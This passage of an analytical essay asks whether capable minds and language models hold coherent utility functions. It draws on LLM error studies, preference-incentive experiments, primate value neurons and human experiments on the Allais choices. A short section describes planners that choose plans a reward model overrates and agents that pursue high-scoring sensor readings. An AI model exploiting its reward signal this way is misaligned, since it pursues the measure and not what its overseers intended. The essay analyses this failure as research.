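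As the example shows, a small change in β can reverse a choice. The reversal may still be consistent with fixed preferences. A preference for treating a person fairly gives a model no reason to split the money if the task no longer mentions a person. Whether the reversal is incoherent depends on whether the two descriptions refer to the same outcome.

### Whether mistakes become more systematic

A system that consistently pursued the wrong goal would make systematic errors. One can therefore look for coherence in a model's failures without asking about its preferences. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided errors into two parts:

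error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the spread of its answers around their average. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by total error. Incoherence in this sense, violating the utility axioms, and being open to a money pump are three different things.

The researchers gave models science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, and usually collected at least 30 answers to each. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. On questions where models reasoned for longer, variance made up a larger share of their errors. The same was true of a model's longer attempts at a single question compared with its shorter ones.

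As Qwen3 models grew, up to 32 billion parameters, variance made up a smaller share of their error on easy questions. On the hardest questions, its share stayed level or rose, though the researchers call this last trend noisy. They expect capable AI to cause accidents more often through unpredictable behaviour than through steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Variance can make up a growing share of a model's error even as the model becomes less erratic, if its bias falls faster. Suppose the correct answer is 0. A weak model answers 2 and 6, so its average is 4, its squared bias is 16 and its variance is 4. A stronger model answers −1 and 2, so its average is 0.5, its squared bias is 0.25 and its variance is 2.25. The stronger model has lower variance, but variance makes up 90 per cent of its error, compared with 20 per cent for the weak model.

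The measure also depends on the correct answer to a task, which may have little to do with a model's goals. A chess player who always wants to win can make different mistakes in every game. So although the results count against the expectation that failures will become more systematic as models improve, they do not show that the models lack stable preferences. The results also qualify the gains from reasoning in the ladder experiment, because Hägele and colleagues found that letting models reason more made errors somewhat less variable, but that this effect was much weaker than the association between variance and unusually long attempts.

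### Whether measured preferences affect a model's work

If a utility function guides a model's behaviour, the model should have a reason to work harder when success leads to an outcome it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They first asked each model to choose between paired outcomes of four kinds: lives saved in different countries, lives saved among followers of different religions, animals saved, and public policies. Utilities fitted to some of these choices predicted 94.4 per cent of the held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every combination of model and kind of outcome.

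The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. For every task, one version of the prompt offered an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking, and another offered one from the bottom third. Three language models judged each pair of texts without seeing the outcomes offered.

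Work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. The 95 per cent confidence interval, from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, includes 50 per cent. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for work done for the preferred outcome.

The judges could detect better work when it existed. When Zhou and Ackerman kept the prize the same but added a plea to make a serious effort, the resulting work won 76.8 per cent of its comparisons and was reliably better in 25 of the 28 combinations. Telling a model that it was "world-class" at the task, rather than "skilled", produced a win rate of 61.2 per cent.

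The plea for effort easily beat the ordinary prompt, so the models had not already reached the limit of their ability. But offering a highly ranked outcome did no better than the ordinary prompt. A larger difference in utility between the two prizes did not help either, and the prospect of saving 1,000 lives had no detectable effect. The result was the same when the models could reason before writing an essay.

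The models may not have believed the offer. For an expected-utility maximiser, the benefit of extra effort is the increase in the chance of winning times the value of the prize. If a model treats the sponsor as fictional, or thinks effort will not change the result, that benefit is zero however much it values the prize. A conscientious worker might also do equally good work for every cause. The experiment does not rule out either explanation.

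Another comparison makes it less likely that the models completely disbelieved the promise. When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, the models' work won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work produced from prompts that named no sponsor or prize. Zhou and Ackerman had removed outright refusals, so the remaining texts were worse. The description of a prize can therefore affect performance. But developers had probably trained the models to avoid the kinds of causes the researchers chose, and a learned aversion to harmful requests could produce this effect without any general tendency to work for preferred outcomes.

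Models' preferences may affect some kinds of behaviour and not others. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier experiments often told models how to act, which made it hard to tell preferences from obedience. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks. Recommending a charity is a choice between outcomes, so it resembles the questions researchers use to measure preferences. Writing a better essay to benefit that charity also requires the model to treat its preference as a reason to do a different task well.

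Some studies have reported a gap between how language models describe themselves on personality questionnaires and how they behave. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* notes that these studies relied on broad traits, which predict specific actions weakly even in people. A fairer test would measure a preference and an action that concern the same thing.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to such a test. It compares models' answers to questions about their preferences with their play in games, using the same four quantities for both: the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, the inequality between them, and the effect on the environment. It covers only the final round of each game, when no later moves remain to plan for, so a failure to think ahead cannot explain a difference. Preferences fitted to the answers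 still did not reliably predict play. The mismatch was most consistent for the model's own payoff, and it varied by game and model for the partner's payoff and the environment.

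## Whether brains and trained networks compute value as a number

A utility function may fit a system's choices even if the system never computes it. On one view, competent choice needs an internal score, because an animal or machine that can trade food against effort or delay must put them on a common scale. On the rival view, rules, habits and direct comparisons can produce the same choices, and the scale exists only in the observer's description. The dispute is partly open to experiment, because neuroscientists can record from and interfere with the cells active during a choice, and engineers can do the same with the parts of a trained network.

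To show that a system chooses by computing values, researchers must decode a value from its internal activity and show that the process that makes the choice uses this value, so that changing it changes the choice in the expected direction. Decoding alone is weak evidence. A mechanic might judge a car's speed from the sound of its engine, but muffling the engine would not slow the car. Similarly, decoding utilities from language models, as Mazeika and colleagues did, does not by itself show that the models use those utilities to choose.

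### Neurons that follow the value of juice

The best-known evidence from brains comes from *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, 2006), which reports recordings from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between juices. In such experiments, experimenters vary the amounts offered, so the choices reveal an exchange rate. If a monkey is indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple, we can express the value of both juices in the same unit.

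The researchers found neurons whose activity followed the value of the juices. Later work sorted the cells into three groups. Some respond to the value of one juice on offer, some to the value of whatever the monkey chooses, and some to which juice it chooses. At the exchange rate above, a cell in the second group should fire about equally when the monkey chooses two drops of grape and when it chooses six of apple. The value responses did not depend on which side of the screen showed which juice, or on the movement the monkey made to choose.

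In *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant for changes of menu* (2007), the same researchers asked whether a juice's value signal depends on which other juice is offered. Harvard's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) illustrates the finding with a restaurant menu, where some neurons would respond the same way to steak whether the other dish was salmon or lobster. This would help explain transitive choice, because choosing by fixed values never leads someone to prefer steak to salmon, salmon to lobster, and lobster to steak.

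### A utility function measured with gambles

The juice experiments measured exchange rates between goods. In *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014) measured utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense from two monkeys' choices between gambles and guaranteed amounts of juice.

The researchers gave 0.1 ml a utility of 0 and 1.2 ml a utility of 1, then looked for the certain amount that a monkey valued as much as an even chance of either. On one day this was 0.76 ml, so they gave that amount a utility of 0.5. They found the amounts with utilities of 0.25 and 0.75 in the same way, using an even chance of 0.1 or 0.76 ml for the first and of 0.76 or 1.2 ml for the second. Further gambles added points to the utility curve. It rose slowly at first, steeply in the middle and slowly again at the top, so the monkeys sought risk when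 the amounts were small and avoided it when they were large. The curve also predicted the monkeys' choices in 12 gambles that had not been used to construct it.

The researchers then recorded from 83 dopamine neurons in the midbrain. These cells fire more when a reward is better than expected, and in many theories this signal guides learning. The monkeys made no choices here. They saw a cue for one of three gambles, each with two equally likely amounts of juice, and then received one of the two amounts. The larger amount was always 0.15 ml above the average for its gamble.

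| Gamble | Average | Larger amount | Slope of utility curve | Response to larger amount (effect size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.4 ml | 0.25 ml | 0.4 ml | Shallow | 0.7 |
| 0.5 or 0.8 ml | 0.65 ml | 0.8 ml | Steep | 1.4 |
| 0.9 or 1.2 ml | 1.05 ml | 1.2 ml | Shallow | 0.6 |

The neurons' response was about twice as large where the utility curve was steep, so it followed the gain in utility. If it had followed the volume of juice, the three responses would have been about equal. The neurons showed this pattern clearly as a group, and 27 of the 83 showed it individually. When the monkeys received the smaller amount, the group responses did not reliably follow the loss of utility. Stauffer and colleagues suggest that this is because these cells fire so slowly at rest that their activity has little room to fall.

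This is striking evidence that a quantity in the brain has the shape of a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, at least over a range of about a millilitre of juice. But the experiment does not show that the monkeys used this quantity to choose. The dopamine signal might instead train whatever makes the choices, without being used in the choices themselves.

### Changing the signal

To test whether value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex affect choice, researchers would like to raise the signal for one juice without changing the signal for the other. But the cells for different juices are intermixed, so an electrode stimulates both kinds. Ballesta, Shi and colleagues, in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices* (2020), found two ways around this problem.

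In the first experiment, monkeys saw two offers one after the other. In 29 sessions the researchers applied a strong current (at least 100 microamps) during the first offer, and the monkeys' choices shifted towards the second. In another 25 sessions they applied it during the second offer, and choices shifted towards the first and became more variable. Ballesta and colleagues conclude that the current disrupted the valuation of whichever offer was on the screen, and that during the second offer it also disrupted the comparison. The shift alone would not prove that the current disrupted valuation, since a monkey distracted from an offer might also be less likely to choose it.

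The second experiment used a weaker current of 50 microamps and tested a more specific prediction. Neurons in this region adapt to the range of values on offer. Suppose that one juice ranges from 0 to 2 units of value and another from 0 to 6, and that the cells for each juice add 0 to 12 spikes a second across its range. One extra spike a second then stands for a sixth of a unit of the first juice and half a unit of the second. A current that adds one spike a second to both groups should therefore favour the second juice by a third of a unit.

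The researchers ran 97 sessions with two monkeys and found the predicted shift towards the juice with the wider range. The correlation between the shift and the difference in range was modest, at about 0.34 or slightly higher, but very unlikely to be due to chance. In 33 pairs of sessions, they kept the same juices, left the electrode in place and changed only the ranges, and the shift tended to follow the ranges. The current also made the monkeys respond faster, as they normally did when the offers were more valuable.

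A later paper, *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, found that weak stimulation could disrupt the comparison without altering the values of the offers. Together these results meet the requirement that changing the signal should change the choice. The shift depended on the range of each juice, which attention or a preference for one movement would not easily explain.

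### The case against value signals

Hayden and Niv (2021) argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that the brain does not compute values by default, though they accept that it may when it has to. They use "value" to mean a single number for an option's worth, on a scale that applies to goods of every kind and does not depend on the alternatives.

Some researchers argue that people can make most choices without computing a numerical value for each option. A thirsty person offered an orange or a car might take the orange, and someone who has to travel would take the car, without working out what either is worth. A person looking for a flat might compare prices first and consider the neighbourhood only if the prices are close. One rule of this kind, the priority heuristic, reproduces both the common answers to Allais's gambles and some circular preferences. In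 laboratory studies where people can choose what information to see, they tend to compare options one feature at a time. Someone adding up each option's value would instead look at all the features of one option before turning to the next.

Signals that correlate with value can also arise in a system that never calculates it. When honeybees look for a new nest, possible sites differ in about 20 ways that matter, such as size and exposure to wind. Each scout checks only three or four of these, and does so inaccurately. Scouts that like a site advertise it, which brings more scouts, until the swarm settles on one site. The amount of advertising correlates with a site's quality, although no bee has calculated the site's overall value.

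A neuron that seems to track value may instead be tracking attention, effort or the identity of the option. Identity is easy to mistake for value because most experiments use only a few options. If each of three juices produces its own arbitrary pattern of activity, some neurons will by chance fire most for the best juice and least for the worst. Hayden and Niv point out that some cells in the orbitofrontal cortex fire less as value rises, and that most show no relation to it. They also cite an early experiment in which neurons responded weakly to a reward when it was paired with a better one and strongly when paired with a worse one. They think most findings fit this pattern better than the one Padoa-Schioppa and Assad reported, in which the response to an option doesn't depend on the alternatives.

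Hayden and Niv suggest that brains often learn what to do directly, instead of learning values. Suppose four actions lead to 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An animal that strengthens successful actions and weakens the others may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It gets as much juice as possible, but its tendencies do not show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

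An experiment on people supports this account. Participants learned which of two options won more often, and separately which of two others lost less often. Suppose, for example, that the worse option in the winning pair gains £1 a quarter of the time, and the better option in the losing pair loses £1 a quarter of the time. The first gains 25p on average and the second loses 25p. But when participants later chose between options like these, they tended to take the one that loses money. This would be a strange mistake if they had learned each option's value, but it makes sense if they had learned to favour one option and avoid the other in each pair.

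### How far the two sides disagree

Ballesta and colleagues' second experiment answers the objection that the evidence is only correlational. In it, extra firing shifted choices toward the juice with the wider range. If the firing encoded only the identity of each juice, there would be no reason to expect this shift. The researchers reason that it occurs only if later stages of the process treat the firing as an amount and scale it to each juice's range.

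Hayden and Niv mainly deny that the brain has a universal scale of value, and the experiment does not show that it has one. Because the cells adapt, the same firing rate stands for different values on different days. The monkeys were also trained for a long time on a task in which only the type and amount of juice mattered, and such a task may encourage calculation that an animal in the wild would not do.

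Hayden and Niv propose a direct test of whether neurons represent value on a scale that works like a currency. Recordings from many neurons at once can distinguish an offer of 0.05 ml of juice from one of 0.10 ml. If the neurons represent amounts of value, two offers of 0.05 ml shown together should produce activity like that for a single offer of 0.10 ml, even the first time the monkey sees the combination. They knew of no experiment that had tried this. A second test would make a monkey prefer an option merely by showing that option more often, then check whether the signal stays the same. They report that activity in value-related regions does change when training of this general kind alters preferences. Someone who thinks the brain computes value could answer that the training changed how much the animal values the option. Hayden and Niv reply that if every change in preference counts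 as a change in value, value explains nothing beyond the preferences themselves.

Hayden and Niv's alternative still uses numbers. The learning method they discuss most, actor-critic, has an actor that chooses and a critic that predicts how much reward will follow from the present situation. Differences between the prediction and the result train both parts. The actor never scores its options, but the critic produces a number by adding up rewards, which must therefore be in one unit. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that this kind of learning presupposes such a common currency, and Stauffer and colleagues' dopamine signal would suit it well. A brain could therefore use something like utility for learning without using it to choose.

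### Silencing part of the brain

If choosing well depends on values in the orbitofrontal cortex, silencing the region should impair choice. Experiments on rodents have given conflicting results. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), who had earlier silenced the outer part of the region, silenced the middle part in rats in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*. The rats went on choosing between goods as before. The silencing did disrupt the same rats in another task known to depend on the middle part, which shows that it worked.

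*Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues, 2020) reports the opposite result in mice choosing between juices. Silencing the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex made the mice's exchange rates between juices erratic and their choices more variable. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (Gore, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) reports that rats in its task needed both the orbitofrontal cortex and a connected region deeper in the brain.

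Differences between the tasks may account for some of this. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, argue that animals don't need the orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices between things whose value they have already experienced. On the view they describe, it represents the structure of a task, which an animal can use to predict outcomes and their value. The rats that chose normally might have relied on habit, or on values computed elsewhere. When disabling a region doesn't impair choice, we learn that the task doesn't require that region, but not whether the animal used a value.

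### Game programs with and without a value estimate

With artificial systems, we know at least in outline what the engineers built. Deep Blue, a chess computer from the 1990s, scored positions with a hand-written formula that counted the pieces and assessed their placement. AlphaGo, a later program for Go, used a neural network that had learned to estimate the chance of winning from a position. Both programs looked ahead through possible moves and used the scores to choose among them. The scores were decodable, since the programs could print them, and changing them would have changed the moves.

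A network can also pick a move without looking ahead, whether or not it computes values. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024) describes a network trained on positions evaluated by Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. The main version computes a value for each legal move, which is the estimated chance of winning after that move, and plays the move with the highest value. The researchers also trained a version only to predict Stockfish's preferred move, and this version produces no estimate of winning.

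Actor-critic training provides a clearer case of a system computing a value that it does not use to choose. Engineers often train a game-playing network with a critic, which estimates future reward and helps the actor, the part that chooses moves, to improve. After training, they can delete the critic, and the actor will make the same moves as long as it does not take the critic's output as an input. If they keep the critic, anyone can read an accurate value for every position from it, but altering that value does not affect the actor's moves unless training resumes.

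The actor may also contain information about value in its own connections, since it has to distinguish good positions from bad ones. A researcher could test this by training a simple formula to predict the result of the game from the actor's internal activity, then changing that activity so that the formula rates a bad position as good. If the actor then chose moves leading to that position, the network would be using a value that no engineer had designed; otherwise, the formula would have detected information that the actor doesn't use to choose its moves.

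### Learning what to value

Chess and Go are also unusual because their rules define success. An agent that plans in the wider world by scoring imagined futures needs a utility function that covers any future it might imagine, and it is hard to see how anyone could write one in advance.

Suppose engineers want an agent to maximise paperclips. If they define utility over what its cameras show, unseen paperclips add nothing, so the agent will do best by staring at those it has. They could instead define utility over the agent's internal picture of the world, where unseen paperclips still count, but then they would have to know in advance how a much more capable system will represent paperclips. The definition would break when that representation changed, as in de Blanc's corridor.

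The practical alternative is for the agent to learn a reward model, a network trained on scored examples of situations to estimate the scores of new ones. People would correct the model's mistakes with further examples. The agent's values could then change with experience, whereas the usual picture of a utility maximiser combines a fixed function with general-purpose planning. A learned approximation also needs much less computation than a function that is consistent over every possible world, as discussed earlier.

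A planner that chooses whichever plan a reward model scores highest tends to choose plans that the model overrates. Suppose it considers 1,000 plans. The model scores 999 of them correctly, at between 0 and 10. The last plan is worthless, but the model gives it 50 because the plan leads to a situation unlike any in the training examples. The planner will choose the worthless plan. The more plans it considers, the more likely it is to find one like this.

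Errors in the agent's reward model might limit how dangerous it could be, since plans that exploit them could make its behaviour incoherent. But the agent would still choose consistently by the scores it has. For instance, if the model gives a high score to certain sensor readings, the agent may pursue those readings very competently.

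## Whether able minds examine their values, and what reflection does to them

An animal or a program can score its options without ever evaluating whether the scores are good. But the view that capable minds will come to hold explicit utility functions depends in part on the assumptions that a mind with enough general ability will examine its own values, and that doing so will bring its preferences closer to the four axioms.

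The assumptions that able minds reflect and that reflection makes preferences more consistent need separate evidence, because evidence for one would not establish the other. A mind can come close to satisfying the axioms without reflecting at all, as many animals do according to the observation that Bales cites. A person could also spend years thinking about what matters to her and find more pairs of options that she cannot rank.

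Experiments on people bear mainly on the second assumption. Experimenters show participants that their choices break an axiom, then record whether the participants change the choices, reject the axiom or do neither.

### Allais's choices

Allais devised the best-known test, a pair of choices. Yudkowsky's switch uses a simplified version of it. Someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets. She first chooses between gambles A and B, then between C and D.

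| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Option A gives $1 million for certain. Option B gives a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Option C gives an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, and option D gives a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Many people choose A over B and D over C.

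No utility function fits both choices. If A has the higher expected utility in the first pair, then

u($1m) > 0.10u($5m) + 0.89u($1m) + 0.01u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u($1m) from both sides gives

0.11u($1m) > 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u(0).

If D has the higher expected utility in the second pair, then

0.10u($5m) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u($1m) + 0.89u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides gives

0.10u($5m) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u($1m),

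which contradicts the result from the first pair. The contradiction holds whatever numbers u assigns, so ordinary risk aversion cannot explain the pattern.

The axiom at fault is independence. Let q be a lottery that gives $5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. A gives an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, B gives an 11 per cent chance of q, and both give $1 million the other 89 per cent of the time. C and D are the same as A and B, except that they give nothing the other 89 per cent of the time. Weber explains in *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* that the second pair is the first with a common 89 per cent chance of $1 million removed, which should make no difference to anyone's preference. Under independence, a person who chooses A over B must prefer $1 million to q, and must therefore choose C over D.

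Allais thought a prudent person could reasonably choose A and D, because A's certainty might be worth something in itself and neither C nor D offers certainty. One can defend these choices within expected utility theory by describing the outcomes more fully. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million may be worse than getting nothing in a draw that would probably have paid nothing anyway. Suppose u(0) = 0, u($1m) = 1 and u($5m) = 1.2, and that regret lowers the utility of drawing ticket 1 with gamble B by 2. B is then worth 0.12 + 0.89 − 0.02 = 0.99, which is less than A's 1, while D is worth 0.12 and C only 0.11. A person who chooses A and D therefore maximises expected utility over outcomes that include regret.

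Whether the choices are inconsistent depends on what counts as an outcome, as with the traveller who goes in circles. One way to avoid assuming regrets a person may not have is to explain the conflict to her and ask what she wants to do about it.

### Savage's second thoughts

Savage, whose own theory includes a version of independence, chose the common pattern when Allais put the problem to him in 1952. He later set out the gambles by ticket number, as in the table. The choice within each pair matters only for the first eleven tickets, and for those C is the same as A and D is the same as B. Savage still wanted the certain million in the first pair, so he reversed his choice in the second.

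*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) opens with Savage's remark that he had "corrected an error" when he reversed his preference between two of Allais's gambles. Savage added that preferences, being entirely subjective, cannot be in error in one important sense, but can be in a subtler one. Nielsen and Rehbeck make the subtler sense precise by calling a violation of an axiom a mistake if the person would abandon it once she understood what the axiom and her choices imply.

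Savage's reasoning removed the conflict, but the table did not determine which choice he should change, since switching from A to B would have satisfied the axiom equally well. He also had an unusual reason to side with the axiom, because he had built a theory on it.

Kenneth MacCrimmon looked for the same change of mind in other people. In work published in 1968, he held free-form discussions with participants about several principles of decision theory and their own violations of them. In a 1974 study, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had 29 people make hypothetical choices and then consider explicit arguments about the independence axiom, but violations of the axiom persisted.

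Neither experiment settles the matter. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, criticise the early studies for small samples, little or no payment, and discussions that the experimenter often guided. A participant who discusses the problem with an expert may change her answer because the argument convinces her, or because she can tell which answer the expert prefers. A participant who keeps her answer may have rejected the argument or not understood it.

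### Asking people which rules they want

Nielsen and Rehbeck designed an experiment to reduce these problems. They recruited 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and paid them according to their decisions. The experiment had three stages.

In the first stage, participants decided which rules should determine their choices. A diagram explained each rule, using coloured circles to represent lotteries the participant had not seen. Under the transitivity rule, for example, a participant who had chosen blue over orange and orange over green would get blue rather than green. If she adopted the rule and the experimenters drew that decision for payment, the rule would determine her choice. Otherwise she would choose for herself.

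Two of the six rules, transitivity and independence, are von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The others were weaker or related conditions, such as choosing the same way when a choice is repeated, or not preferring a lottery that, for every possible sum, gives a lower chance of winning more than that sum. The experiment did not cover completeness or continuity. It could not have detected a preferential gap, because participants had to choose one lottery or another and could not express indifference.

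The researchers also offered a reversed version of each rule. Under reversed transitivity, for instance, a person who chose blue over orange and orange over green gets green over blue. Nobody has a good reason to want this, so the number of people who adopt reversed rules indicates how many are confused, eager to please or unwilling to make their own choices.

In the second stage, participants made 33 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. The researchers had picked many of these choices from earlier studies because people often break the axioms when making them. In the third stage, each participant saw every conflict between a rule she had adopted and the choices she had made. She could drop the rule, change her choices, do both or do nothing.

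Eighty-three per cent of participants adopted independence as a rule, and the same share adopted transitivity, while only 14 and 11 per cent adopted the respective reversed versions. But 75 per cent of those who adopted independence later broke it, and 43 per cent of those who adopted transitivity broke that rule. Across all six rules, participants broke rules they had adopted 30 per cent of the time and rules they had not adopted 24 per cent of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

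Approving of an axiom therefore did not help people obey it. A mind that tries to make itself consistent must endorse a principle and also notice when a choice falls under it. A person looking at two lotteries on a screen has little to remind her of a choice she made ten minutes earlier.

When participants saw that their choices conflicted with a rule, they changed the choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent of 468 cases, dropped the rule in 13 per cent, and left the conflict unresolved in 37 per cent. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations can be mistakes by people's own standards, but they do not claim that violations are mistakes in general.

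### Persuasion and deference

The results for transitivity and independence differ greatly, which the overall figures don't show. The table shows what participants did about their conflicts with these two rules and with the reversed versions. It includes a second experiment, in which Nielsen and Rehbeck tested independence online with 500 people.

| Rule | Conflicts | Left as they were | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit | Other changes |
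|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% | 12% |
| Reversed transitivity | 22 | 23% | 50% | 0% | 27% |
| Independence | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Reversed independence | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% | 10% |
| Independence (online) | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Reversed independence (online) | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

There is good evidence that transitivity persuaded people. They usually changed their choices to satisfy the real rule, but never to satisfy the reversed one. If they had only been deferring to a rule on the screen, the results for the two rules would have been much more similar.

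Online, participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31 per cent of conflicts, and changed them to fit the opposite rule just as often. In the laboratory, participants changed their choices to fit independence somewhat more often than to fit its opposite, but the difference could have been due to chance. Some of the people who changed their choices to fit independence may have found it convincing, but the experiment cannot distinguish them from people who would have followed any rule they had ticked earlier.

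The comparison is not quite fair to independence, because the people who adopt a reversed rule may be unusual. In the online experiment, those who understood the instructions less well were more likely to adopt one. Nielsen and Rehbeck addressed this in the laboratory by looking only at people who adopted both a rule and its reversed version. These people changed their choices in 40 per cent of conflicts with the real rules, compared with 19 per cent of conflicts with the reversed ones. But this result pools all six rules, so the popular rules may account for the difference.

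Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time. They found evidence that people regard violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The second rule, which is different from the independence axiom despite its name, requires someone who chooses soup from a menu of soup, salad and pie to choose soup again when the pie has sold out. They found no such evidence for the independence axiom or the other three rules. They then ran a new experiment with 451 people that tested only the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It confirmed the original results, though with smaller effects.

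Their explanation is that some rules are harder to apply. To see that two choices violate independence, a person has to recognise the part that two mixtures of lotteries share, and she may not see it even when the conflict is explained on the screen. If so, the people who kept their choices had not rejected the axiom. The people who changed their choices may also not have understood what they were agreeing to.

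Tiredness also plays a part. In a version of the experiment where participants paid $1 to make their own choice instead of using a rule, they left 33 per cent of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 65 per cent at their last, though the conflicts had not become more reasonable. Reflection takes effort, as AI Impacts' list of conditions for self-reform would suggest, and people stop when the effort no longer seems worthwhile.

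Experimenters can avoid suggesting an answer by not mentioning axioms. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) summarises studies in which people faced the same choices over several rounds or had a chance to revise them. Their choices generally moved closer to expected utility. In another study, people compared the same gambles in a simple form and in a two-stage form. When they then saw both forms together, on average they revised their answers to agree with independence. Reconsideration can therefore increase consistency without an explicit appeal to a rule. But when later experimenters repeated Slovic and Tversky's approach and gave people arguments against the choices they had made, many kept to choices that violated the axiom.

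### Breaking a rule on purpose

Herweg and colleagues suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design made the axioms look better than they are. Any sensible rule is attractive next to a reversed one. The diagrams also didn't show why someone might want to break a rule. Only people who had adopted a rule and then broken it could revise their decisions, so the count left out anyone who disliked the rule from the start, broke it and would have kept breaking it.

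In their own experiment at the University of Bonn, Herweg and colleagues offered no reversed rules and called the rules "choice assistants". Participants reviewed all their choices for each rule together, whether or not the choices conflicted with it. The main analysis covers 237 people and four rules: transitivity, the avoidance of dominated lotteries, consistency between equivalent lotteries, and branch independence. Branch independence is the part of the independence axiom that Allais's choices violate. It means that if two gambles offer the same prize with the same probability, replacing that prize with the same new one in both should not reverse a person's preference between them.

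The researchers chose lotteries where regret might give people a reason to break the rules. In one choice, a draw has four possible results.

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give €30 with probability 0.2. The first gives at least €9 with probability 0.62 and the second with probability 0.58, so the first is better on probabilities alone. But a person who takes the first has a 20 per cent chance of getting nothing when the second would have given her €30. Herweg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with smaller prizes, in which 42 per cent of 90 people chose the second lottery.

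Regret can also lead to circular preferences. Suppose a bag contains equal numbers of red, white and blue balls, and a person can hold one of three tickets.

| | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket X | £10 | £20 | £30 |
| Ticket Y | £20 | £30 | £10 |
| Ticket Z | £30 | £10 | £20 |

Each ticket gives an equal chance of £10, £20 or £30, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory treats all three as the same lottery. But suppose she measures each disappointment by the square of the sum she missed, so that one large disappointment matters more to her than two small ones. If she takes X over Y, she may miss £10 on red or £10 on white, a total of 100 + 100 = 200. If she takes Y over X, she may miss £20 on blue, which counts as 400. She therefore prefers X to Y and, by the same reasoning, Y to Z and Z to X.

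Explaining the cycle to her would not necessarily make her give it up. She has the same reason for each preference, and she may still care about missed prizes after she sees that this concern leads to a cycle. She would have to weigh it against the danger of a money pump.

Under these conditions, the rules were less popular than in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment. Of the participants, 68 per cent adopted transitivity and only 40 per cent adopted branch independence, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck had found 82 per cent support for a principle very similar to branch independence. The gap suggests that people's approval of an axiom depends heavily on how experimenters present it. As before, people who adopted a rule were no less likely to break it than people who did not.

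Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person finally accepted the rule and changed her choices to satisfy it, and as intentional if she finally declined the rule and continued to break it. Of 948 combinations of person and rule, 59 per cent involved no violation and about 25 per cent fell clearly into one of these two groups. Of the violations in that 25 per cent, 70 per cent were intentional. Intentional violations were significantly more common than mistakes for every rule except the avoidance of dominated lotteries, where the two were about equally common.

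They could also classify nearly half of the participants. Of these, 24 per cent never broke a rule, 24 per cent broke rules only by mistake, and 52 per cent broke at least one intentionally.

The word "intentional" may be too strong for some of these people. The group would include someone who declined a rule at the start, broke it, and then clicked through the final stage without thinking. Nielsen and Rehbeck's evidence of fatigue makes such cases plausible. The regret explanation is also uncertain. Half of the participants saw the lotteries in a table that lined up the results of each draw and made missed prizes easy to spot, while the others read written descriptions. If regret were the main cause, violations would probably be more common among those who saw the table, but the researchers found no systematic difference between the two groups.

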